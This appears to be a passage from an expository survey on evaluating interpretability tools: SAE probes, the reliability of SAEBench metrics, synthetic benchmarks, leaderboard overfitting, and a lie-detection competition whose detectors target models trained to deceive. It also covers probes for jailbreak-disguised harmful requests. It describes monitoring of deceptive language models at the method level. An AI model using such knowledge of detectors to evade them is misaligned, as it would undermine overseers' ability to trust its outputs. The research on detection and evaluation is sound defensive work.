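An SAE probe classifies an input using the entries in the SAE's list, called latents, instead of the raw activation. Kantamneni and colleagues kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, then trained a linear classifier on them. If each latent matched one concept, the classifier could ignore most irrelevant details, which should help most when data is scarce or messy.

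The researchers had many SAEs and probe settings to choose from, so luck could have decided the comparison between SAE probes and ordinary probes. Suppose a researcher has 5 ordinary probes and 20 SAE probes, all with a true AUROC of 0.80, and each test score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best test score will average about 0.823 among the 5 ordinary probes and about 0.839 among all 25 probes. The SAE probes seem to add 0.016, although they are no better than the ordinary probes.

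Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by having their simulated practitioner choose methods by validation score, a rule they call the "quiver of arrows". The practitioner chose first from five ordinary methods, each with ten settings, then from the same methods plus SAE probes, and each time reported only the chosen method's test score. In the example above, the reported score would average 0.80 both times, because luck in the validation score doesn't carry over to the test score.

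The researchers weren't surprised that SAE probes failed to help when data was plentiful, so they made the task harder by using as few as two training examples or limiting one class to 5% of the data. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any setting, although the practitioner chose them for up to 40 datasets.

The rule works only if the validation data resembles the test data. When the researchers flipped some of the training labels, the validation labels were wrong too, so they compared a single SAE probe with a single ordinary one. They did the same for eight datasets with altered test examples, such as translations. The ordinary probe did better on average in both cases. One latent detected sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all.

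### How a better baseline removed most of a gain

Bricken and colleagues used every token in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last. Bricken and colleagues took each latent's highest value across the tokens. This suits latents because a latent is usually zero unless its concept appears, so the maximum shows whether the concept appeared anywhere in the text. For the ordinary probe, they took the maximum of each number in the raw activation, which is much less informative.

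When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use each latent's maximum activation across the text but kept last-token probes as the baseline, the SAE win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then added a baseline probe that also uses the whole text. It learns one vector that sets each token's weight and another that scores each token, and it outputs the weighted average of the scores. With this probe in the baseline, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The misleading 19.6% also came from many datasets, so a large collection does not by itself prevent comparisons against a weak baseline.

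The percentages look more precise than they are. No whole number of wins gives 2.2% out of 113 datasets, or out of the 60 that the paper reports using for the maximums. All three percentages would fit 46 datasets, with 1, 9 and 4 wins. If that is the right count, SAEs won on five fewer datasets against the better baseline.

The researchers wanted SAEs to beat the baselines. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, they write that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" several times, until they found a stronger baseline. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant.

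### Harmful requests behind new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion from one practical task. They trained probes to recognize harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. They trained on four jailbreaks and tested on two others. They also turned harmful text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting alarming language.

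SAE probes using five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse on new jailbreaks, while ordinary probes were nearly perfect on both. Researchers had expected the SAE probes to handle new jailbreaks better, because a probe limited to a few latents should pick up fewer accidental clues. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap with ordinary probes but did not close it.

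SAEs had helped Smith and colleagues notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as final brackets, and they removed these differences before the comparison. This favored the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned the differences. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this but think they could have found the differences without SAEs.

The team decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own" and also cited other groups' negative results, including those from AxBench. Two members had also worked on the 113-dataset comparison, so the two projects are not entirely independent.

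Samuel Marks, who helped design the benchmark suite SAEBench, objected that this kind of test doesn't measure how well an SAE breaks activations down into concepts, and that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalize better than ordinary probes. Smith and colleagues partly concede the point. "Harmful intent" may be a mixture of many things the model represents, in which case an ordinary probe can learn the mixture while the SAE correctly separates the parts. The experiments rank classifiers fairly, but they are weaker evidence of which method describes the network better.

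### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench was meant to evaluate SAEs more broadly, and it has become the standard suite for comparing them. David Chanin, who helped create the suite, audited six of its measurements in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

| Measurement | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | whether a few latents predict a label, on 5 datasets |
| sae-probes | the same, on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets |
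| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether removing some latents makes a biased probe less biased |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether removing some latents harms one probe and spares others |
| Automated interpretation | whether a written description of a latent predicts when it is active |
| RAVEL | whether editing latents can change one fact, such as a city's country, and leave others alone |

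SCR starts with a probe that has learned a spurious correlation. For example, if every doctor in the training data is male and every nurse is female, a probe for professions will partly detect gender. SCR sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much the probe improves on balanced data. TPP trains a probe for each of four professions, sets to zero the N latents that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more accuracy that probe loses than the other three. N is usually 10 in both, but researchers also report results for values from 2 to 500.

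### The smallest reliable difference

Chanin ran each measurement five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), so any spread in the scores is noise.

Let *s* be the standard deviation of the five scores. If two researchers each score one SAE once, both scores contain this noise, so the variance of the difference is *s*² + *s*² = 2*s*² and its standard deviation is √2 × *s*. With an exactly known *s*, a difference would need to exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations to be significant at the usual 95% level. Five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, and the *t*-distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for this by raising 1.96 to 2.776. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

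2.776 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*.

These are some of the results for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents:

| Score | Average | *s* | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

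On the last line, one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another for a single run of each to show that it was better.

Papers on SAEs often claim improvements of a few hundredths. For example, in Chanin's audit, a smaller Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents averaged 0.756 on one-latent sparse probing, 0.034 higher than the larger SAE. A researcher who ran each SAE once and found this gap could not claim that the smaller one was better, because the gap is below the threshold of 0.035.

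Repeating the runs makes the comparison more sensitive. With five runs of each SAE, the threshold becomes 2.306 × √(2/5) × *s* ≈ 1.46*s*, or 0.013, and the lead of 0.034 is clearly real. (Chanin gives about 1.6*s* for three runs and 1.0*s* for five, but the formula in the same appendix gives 2.27*s* and 1.46*s*.)

But on sae-probes, which measures the same thing on 113 datasets instead of 5, both SAEs average 0.763. The smaller SAE's lead is therefore reliable only for those five datasets. Rerunning a benchmark with new seeds averages out randomness in the software, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of datasets.

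### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also scored SAEs at intervals during training, assuming that a good quality measure should rise as they train. TPP fell for all four SAEs when N was 50 or more. SCR fell for all four at N = 500, and for two of them even at N = 10.

A benchmark score that falls as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains may be correct. Training targets only reconstruction and sparsity, so the SAE might really get worse at separating concepts.

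Chanin tested whether the suite could distinguish similar SAEs by training four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three training runs each. For each of 34 scores, Chanin calculated how much of the variation came from the variant and how much from the training seed or when the measurement was taken. Only seven scores clearly separated the variants. Four were basic measures, mostly of reconstruction, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and one RAVEL score. Fifteen scores showed no detectable difference between the variants.

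The variants ranked in the same order on reconstruction in all three rounds of training, so they do differ in some way, and a benchmark's failure to separate them can't be assumed to mean that they are equally good. Among the reliable scores, one variant always came first on the reconstruction measures, while another always came first on sae-probes with five latents.

For nine of the 34 scores, each of the three rounds of training produced a different winner among the four variants. Random scores would have produced about 13 such results, because three random picks from four variants all differ in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 of 64 cases, or 37.5%. Chanin therefore treats the nine as an illustration and not as separate evidence.

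### The perfect SAE that SCR marked down

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so Chanin used artificial activations to check the scores against a known answer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate these from 16,384 invented features, each of which is a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions. An activation is

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b,

where each d is a feature's direction, each c is its strength, and b is a constant. On average, only 34 features are active at a time and the other strengths are zero. There are 21 times as many features as dimensions, so the directions have to overlap.

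The features also depend on one another, as concepts might. Many are arranged in hierarchies, where a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" are never active together. The features range from common to rare.

Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers the features. One pairs the SAE's directions with the true ones and averages their cosine similarity. The other, F1, measures whether each latent is active at the right times. It combines the fraction of a latent's activations that are correct with the fraction of its feature's appearances that it detects.

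Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and ran artificial versions of three SAEBench measurements on them. Sparse probing mostly did well. Its rank correlation with the match in direction was 0.48 to 0.87 for features the SAEs could be expected to learn. But when the probe could use 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features.

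The correlation between SCR score and SAE quality was 0.65 when N = 10 latents were set to zero but −0.64 at N = 500, where better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the first 4,096 true features, and even at N = 10, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so setting ten to zero also removes latents that the probe may need.

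TPP had almost no correlation with the SAEs' true quality at N = 10 and a correlation of 0.60 at N = 500. But during training, TPP gave sensible-looking results at small values of N and not at large ones, so no value clearly passes both tests. TPP also tracked quality better when Chanin tested it on features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, which suggests it measures something other than what its designers intended.

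Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP to compare SAEs. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the artificial data, but the new versions had only five trained SAEs each. With five items, a rank correlation between unrelated scores has a standard deviation of 0.5. The low ranking of the perfect SAE is stronger evidence.

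Dropping SCR and TPP would also make some faults harder to detect, as another of Chanin's experiments shows. An SAE's encoder decides which latents are active, and its decoder gives each latent a direction. Chanin took a working SAE and shuffled the directions, which would make it useless for steering. Its sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, and its scores for sparse probing and automated interpretation barely changed. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and TPP and RAVEL also fell sharply. Of the six measurements, only RAVEL both detected this fault and had little noise, but SAEBench provides RAVEL data for only one language model.

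The audit also raises doubts about SAEBench's best-known finding, that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better than their rivals, but the finding is probably right. Karvonen and colleagues reported margins of 30–40% on SCR and on a test for latents that fail on an arbitrary subset of their examples. They mostly used SCR with N = 20. In Chanin's repeat runs, that score averaged 0.263, so a 30% lead would be about 0.08. The smallest reliable difference was about 0.03, so random noise can't explain such a margin. At this N, SCR still correlated positively with quality on the artificial data. Matryoshka SAEs also recovered the true features best in SynthSAEBench, despite their poor reconstruction.

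### What known answers can reveal

Besides checking benchmarks, artificial data can test explanations for why SAEs perform poorly. The best SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested on such data had an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for ordinary probes trained on the same activations. Every concept in this data is a direction, so the common defense that language models may not store concepts as simple directions can't explain the gap.

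The researchers also tested a Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time, always taking the one that best explains what is left of the activation. When they reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved while every other design's got worse. Ranking the designs by reconstruction would have put it first, even though it recovered the true features less well. It probably used accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations.

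Skirzyński and colleagues used the same approach for concept bottleneck models. The first task was to sort cartoon robots into two made-up types, Glorps and Drents, using nine body parts and a rule that the researchers controlled. They tested a standard bottleneck model and three newer designs that can use information from the image beyond the listed concepts. An ordinary neural network with no concepts was 88% accurate.

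They gave the models either the concepts in the true rule or an incomplete list. To make the incomplete list, they replaced "pointy or flat feet" with the six specific foot shapes in the training images, although the test images contained ten. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after a perfect annotator corrected all its concepts:

| Model | True concepts, before | True concepts, after | Incomplete list, before | Incomplete list, after |
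|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

Each model comes first in one column, though some leads are within the margin of error. A paper that reported only one of these conditions could make any of the four models look best. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore say their benchmarks are meant "to diagnose models rather than rank them".

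Researchers can also explain the failures because they know the rule. When the concept list was incomplete, the standard model was 92% accurate on robots with familiar feet and 77% accurate on the rest, even with every listed concept corrected. With the true concepts, it was 93% and 91% accurate, so the missing concept accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two groups. Researchers couldn't have traced the problem this way on CUB-200.

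Another experiment compared two imperfect annotators, a simulated expert and a language model. Both were right about 80% of the time, so average accuracy would have ranked them equally, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model's only 11%. Most of the language model's errors were about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

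The second task is to check completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid if all 27 of its rows, columns and blocks contain each digit once, so a single wrong concept can make the answer wrong. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error on a board is 1 − 0.99²⁷, or 24%, and with a 3% error rate it is 56%. Similarly, in the experiments, blurrier images made each concept detector only a few points less accurate but raised the share of boards with at least one error from a quarter to more than half.

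The models could leave uncertain boards to a person, as long as they were 99% accurate on the rest. The standard bottleneck model handled about 80% of the boards by itself when the images were sharp and 59% when they were blurry. The ordinary network handled less than 5% in either case. A benchmark that reported only average concept accuracy would not have shown most of the loss from blurring.

### Whether artificial data resembles real models

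Real networks may not work the way these benchmarks assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess how many features a language model has, how strongly those features are correlated and how they form hierarchies. Real features may not be straight directions, and there may be "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to simulate.

They regard the benchmark as a minimum standard, arguing that an SAE that fails when every concept is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. This is plausible but not certain, because their features point in nearly random directions, and a design that fails on those might succeed on a real network whose features have a more helpful arrangement. The overall ranking of designs stayed the same when they varied the correlations, the depth of the hierarchy and how often features are active. That makes the ranking more credible, but only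 within the kinds of structure they included.

The artificial data also reproduces several known results from language models. For example, SAE probes do worse than ordinary ones, and Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction. But some of those results come from SAEBench, so it is partly circular for Chanin to use the artificial data to judge SAEBench. Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison, which doesn't rely on SCR or TPP, provides some outside support.

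Skirzyński and colleagues warn that the accuracy figures from their own tasks may be too high for real data, and they expect a finding to carry over only to real tasks that share its cause. For example, the Sudoku result should apply to checking whether every required section of a government form is complete, since one missing section makes the form invalid. They also confirmed one of the robot results on two real datasets, where models with automatically generated concepts again became less accurate when someone corrected the concepts.

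Such confirmation is harder to get for SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend trying new designs on artificial data and then testing the promising ones on SAEBench, but most of SAEBench's scores can't detect a small improvement. A researcher would have to train each design several times and use the 113 probing datasets instead of the original five, and would still learn little about steering.

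## Repeated testing and overfitting to a leaderboard

Rerunning a benchmark doesn't remove the luck in the choice of test items. If every paper uses the same items, the more methods researchers try on them, the luckier the best one is likely to be. People often say then that a field has "overfitted" to its test, but they use the word for at least four problems:

| Problem | Example | What could expose it |
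|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of many tries | A team tests hundreds of lie detectors on the same transcripts and reports the highest score | New transcripts from the same source |
| Tuning to an artifact | A truth probe detects final periods | Data that someone built in a different way |
| Leaked test items | A language model trains on a web page that contains the test | Items written after the model's training |
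| Publishing only successes | Twenty groups try a method, and only the group with a good result writes a paper | A public record of planned experiments |

A remedy for one problem may not fix another. New transcripts from the same source, for example, would contain the same artifact as the old ones. Publishing only successes can mislead readers even if each group runs just one test. If 20 groups test a useless method and each has a 5% chance of a fluke, the chance that at least one gets a publishable result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

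Al Zami and colleagues guarded against selective reporting by writing down six tests before scoring them. They had built a lie-detecting direction by having a model play deceptive and honest characters, including ten that they added to a published set. The additions raised the average AUROC by 0.101, but about one in six random additions raised it by as much. The planned test therefore failed, and they reported the failure.

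### How far luck can carry 290 detectors

For the first problem, a short derivation gives the worst case. Suppose researchers test a method on n independent items. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). If they test k methods, all fixed in advance, the chance that *any* of the k accuracies is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting 2ke^(−2nt²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

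t = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k measured accuracies lie within t of the true ones.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, built about 290 detector programs for a lie-detection competition in July 2026. Each of the competition's datasets had 400 transcripts. For k = 290, n = 400 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln(11,600)/800), or about 0.11. For a single detector it would be 0.07. Trying 290 detectors instead of one widens the margin by only about 0.04 because k is inside a logarithm.

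The number of items matters more. Researchers would need about 1,900 transcripts to reduce the margin for 290 detectors to 0.05. With 164 items, the number of animal statements in Bürger and colleagues' collection, the margin would be 0.17.

Luck usually inflates the best score by less than the bound allows. If all 290 detectors were truly 80% accurate and made unrelated errors, each measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the highest would average about 86%. Real detectors are often variants of one another that fail on the same transcripts, so the best one would gain less from luck. EleutherAI's researchers also spread their tests over 27 datasets. The formula is for accuracy and doesn't apply directly to AUROC, which compares pairs of items, but the best of many AUROCs is inflated for the same reason.

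### When each try depends on the last score

The bound assumes that researchers choose all their methods before seeing any scores. *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on leaderboard design, explains that competitions break this assumption because entrants submit one method after another and learn from each result.

An entrant with no skill can exploit this. Suppose the entrant submits 290 sets of random yes-or-no answers to 400 questions. Each set scores about 50%, some a little above and some a little below. The entrant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that each set is now right on about 52% of the test questions, and then takes a majority vote of all 290. The vote is right on about 75% of the test questions but only 50% of new ones. The random submissions can all stay within the bound of 0.11, but the vote's test score is too high by about 0.25 because the entrant used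 the earlier scores to construct the vote.

We can repair the bound by counting every method the entrant *might* have submitted. Suppose the entrant learns from each score only whether the submission beat the previous best. There is one possible first submission, two possible second ones, four possible third ones, and so on, for a total of about 67 million over 26 rounds. For 400 items, the margin is 0.16, compared with 0.09 for 26 methods fixed in advance. If the entrant instead learns the exact number of correct answers each time, the margin grows to 0.44, so the bound provides almost no guarantee.

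EleutherAI's team had made 26 submissions by the end of the second week. The researchers used most of them to test hypotheses they had written down beforehand, and updated their best method after each informative result. This is a good way to do research, but it makes later submissions depend on earlier results, which weakens the guarantee.

Many tries never appear on a leaderboard. A researcher who searches over 16 layers and *POOLBENCH*'s 19 pooling rules and four ways of computing a vector has 1,216 possible probes. If the researcher picks the best one on the test data and reports only that one, the other 1,215 are hidden tries, and the margin for 400 items rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

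Al Zami and colleagues' direction shows how much the choice of layer can matter. They chose in advance to use each model's middle layer, where the direction's average AUROC across datasets was 0.453 for a Qwen model, compared with 0.852 at one later layer. Luck in the choice of test items probably can't explain such a large gap, so the later layer may really be better. But they found it only by looking at the test results, as they acknowledge. Testing that layer on new data would show whether the choice holds up.

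### New test sets for old image models

Image recognition offers a good test of how much harm repeated testing does in practice. Researchers had been tuning models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, drawing from the original sources and following the original labeling instructions.

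A model's score can fall on a new test set for three reasons:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is the part of the old score that came from tuning to the old test images. The distribution gap is the difference in difficulty between the old and new kinds of image. The sampling error comes from which images happened to be in the new set, and with 10,000 images it is at most about 1 point.

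Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the best model's lead over AlexNet, an early network, grew from 26.4 points on the old images to 28.2 on the new ones. If years of tuning had only overfitted models to the old images, that lead should have shrunk.

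Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. Their results are strong evidence that the progress was real, but weaker evidence about the size of the adaptivity gap, since tuning that helped every model equally would not have changed the models' ranking.

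ImageNet's size may also have made it unusually safe. Researchers mostly tested on 50,000 images, and the bound for a set that large is only 1.3 points, even with a million methods fixed in advance. Image models also tend to get the same images wrong, so a test set that happens to be easy raises all their scores and has less effect on their ranking.

The competition site Kaggle provides another comparison because it splits each hidden test set in two, using one part for a public leaderboard during the competition and the other for the final, private ranking. When organizers split the data at random, there is no distribution gap, so a consistent drop from public to private scores is a sign of overfitting. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), the two scores generally rise and fall together, though both can vary considerably and some competitions have large gaps. A 2019 study of many Kaggle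 competitions, led by Rebecca Roelofs, likewise found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Overfitting does happen, however, and Kaggle users have often complained on the site's forums about public scores that turned out to be inflated.

These results are only partly reassuring about concept datasets, because many of them have a few hundred items and probes train so quickly that one researcher can try thousands in an afternoon. Nobody seems to have rebuilt a popular concept dataset using its original procedure and retested the published probes on the new version.

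### Leaked test items

Even a large test set can give inflated scores if the model has already seen the answers. Language models train on much of the public web, which includes many benchmarks. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote over a thousand new school math problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Some families of models did several points worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. Many of the leading models did about equally well on both. Leakage therefore inflated some scores but didn't account for most of the models' ability.

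There seems to be no direct evidence that concept datasets have leaked into training data, though the conditions for it exist. Azaria and Mitchell's statements have been online with their labels since 2023, and others have copied them several times. A model that has read "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" in such a file may process it differently from a false statement it has never seen. A probe could then separate familiar sentences from unfamiliar ones and appear to detect truth. Leakage could also change the behavior a lie detector is supposed to catch, if a model recognizes a published insider-trading scenario as a test.

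Researchers could check this with little effort by writing new statements from unused rows of the original tables and training probes on both old and recent models. If the new statements are just harder, as with ImageNet, probes on models trained before 2023 should lose about as much accuracy as probes on recent models. A larger loss on the recent models would point to leakage.

### A month of lie detection

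Aletheia's Quest, the competition EleutherAI's team entered, is probably the best public example of how a leaderboard affects research on probes. Cadenza Labs, the group behind Liars' Bench, ran it with the National Deep Inference Fabric, which provided remote access to the models. According to the competition's page, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), there was $50,000 in prizes, and entries would be ranked at the end by average AUROC on hidden test sets. Nine independent teams made the datasets.

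Most of what follows comes from EleutherAI's account. Its authors were not neutral observers, because they led the competition for most of the month, lost the lead on the last day, and published their criticisms before the final results.

Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted at least one detector. "Black-box" detectors could read a conversation, question the suspect model and consult a smaller model as a judge. "White-box" detectors could also use the suspect's activations and output probabilities. Teams could submit every 30 minutes and see their scores on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over three families of models:

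| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: language model judge | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Baseline: probe averaged over the reply | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| Baseline: probe on a follow-up question | 0.740 | 0.523 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 |

The organizers' own judge had nearly solved Iris before anyone entered, so Iris was as uninformative as GLUE became once models passed the human baseline. On Notus, every baseline was close to chance on average. Almost all of EleutherAI's black-box improvement, from an overall average of 0.758 to 0.926, therefore came from Notus. Although the leaderboard averaged both tests, it mostly ranked detectors by their performance on Notus.

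The leaderboard also influenced research in ways unrelated to the merits of the methods. In the first week, the team yy reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 with a black-box detector, while EleutherAI had 0.71. The organizers later disqualified yy's entry for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed, but by then EleutherAI's team had decided to concentrate on black-box methods because of it.

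In the team's final black-box detector, the judge first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrites the reply as a list of plain factual claims. It then decides twice whether the reply is honest or deceptive, with the order of the options reversed the second time. The white-box version adds the suspect's own verdict on the conversation, which is shown to the suspect as if someone else had written the reply.

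A judge like this can succeed without finding any sign of lying in the reply. EleutherAI's researchers chose 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired all 120 with the same reply, a denial of knowing the answer. Three judges still separated the false denials from the honest ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking only whether one judge could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models' training texts overlap, so they can often answer the same questions. A judge that scores well on trivia lies might therefore fail when the suspect model lies about information that only it has.

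The probes were less dependable. EleutherAI's team trained more than ten, mostly difference-of-means directions, and many did well on the development data but fell toward chance or reversed on the leaderboard. The final entry used only one probe, and only for transcripts in which the model had used tools and the judge found no factual claims to check.

By the last two weeks, the team no longer trusted the leaderboard to choose between its best detectors. Two of them could score within a few thousandths of each other and still behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of lie. The team therefore assembled its own test, the "gauntlet", with 6,168 examples in 28 parts. Some came from public sources such as Liars' Bench and TruthfulQA, and the team created others, including lies of omission by agents and identically worded denials.

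After the competition, they ran the five probes they still had on the gauntlet, and every one showed a statistically significant reversal on at least one of the 28 parts. This is weaker evidence against the probes than it seems, because repeated testing can produce failures by chance as well as successes. A probe that was exactly at chance on every part would have about a 51% chance of at least one false reversal if each part had the usual two-sided 5% error rate. The reversals are probably still real, because other researchers have found large ones on other data.

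### Results on the hidden test sets

On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI with roughly 0.97 on the white-box validation leaderboard and 0.95 on the black-box one. The hidden test had ten datasets, and the top white-box entry averaged 0.868 on the eight for which Al Zami and colleagues could compare detectors. The winner of the white-box track had the suspect model judge its own transcript.

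The hidden datasets contained other kinds of lies, so the gap between 0.97 and 0.868 does not measure overfitting to the leaderboard. The best score on each dataset ranged from 0.610, for the bluffing game Blood on the Clocktower, to 0.992. The organizers could isolate the adaptivity gap by writing new items for Iris and Notus with the original procedures and rescoring the submitted detectors, which the rules require teams to make public.

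Al Zami and colleagues also applied their own detectors to the eight datasets, after fixing their procedure in advance:

| Detector | Average AUROC | Rank among 30 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Top entry | 0.868 | 1 |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.784 | 5 |
| Direction from deceptive and honest characters | 0.705 | 11 |
| That direction plus one for hidden knowledge | 0.657 | 16 |

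The last row was their chosen detector. Including the model's written reasoning raised the score for the direction in the third row to 0.799, which would have placed it third. They had listed that setting in advance as secondary, so they kept 16th place as their main result, though a less careful team could have reported third place from the same experiments.

An ordinary probe would have placed fifth, even after 19 teams had spent a month trying to do better. However, the ranks are imprecise. The margin of error for the detector in 16th place runs from 13th to 20th, partly because the datasets are small and one contains only 26 lies. The official white-box scores may also be flawed. The organizers corrected their starter software on July 22, and it is unclear whether the official activations for some Qwen models came from the versions trained to lie or from the original model.

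### Hiding and replacing test sets

Hiding a test set keeps its items out of training data, as long as nobody leaks them, but it doesn't stop entrants from learning about them through scores. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* ran submitted code on responses that the organizers had never released, and for about three months it returned a result for every submission. An entrant could have used those results to tune a method to the responses without seeing them.

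Organizers can limit this by revealing less about scores. *The Ladder* proposes a leaderboard that shows a new score only when a submission clearly beats the entrant's previous best, so the random-guessing entrant could no longer learn which sets to reverse. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) finds that entrants can still exploit these best scores and suggests adding noise by recalculating each one on a random resample of the test items. The noise also makes feedback less accurate for honest entrants.

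A separate test set that each team uses only once is safer. Luck can still inflate the winning score, since it is the highest of many, but organizers can correct for this by testing the winner again on new items.

Secrecy also makes it harder to find faults in the data. Outsiders discovered CoLA's disputed labels and SNLI's telltale words by reading the examples, which they can't do with a hidden set. EleutherAI's researchers say they can't tell why black-box detectors did so well on Iris and Notus, because they don't know what those two sets contain. Someone also has to run everyone's code, which requires limits that favor some methods. Aletheia's Quest, for example, allowed 30 minutes per dataset and no internet access.

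Regularly replacing the test set addresses both leaks and repeated tries, and organizers can publish each retired set for inspection. But every replacement needs new labels, and datasets about lies also need new checks of what each model believes. Scores from different years are also hard to compare. Recht and colleagues closely followed ImageNet's documentation when they built a new version of its test set, yet most models scored more than ten points lower on it. Organizers can run a few unchanged methods on both the old and new sets to measure how much of a drop comes from the items.

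EleutherAI's researchers proposed two-week competition rounds, with the winners revealing their methods after each round, mainly because they had learned more from one conversation with SAIN after the competition than from the previous two weeks of working alone. If each round also had a new test set, a detector that had merely adapted to the previous set would lose its advantage within two weeks.
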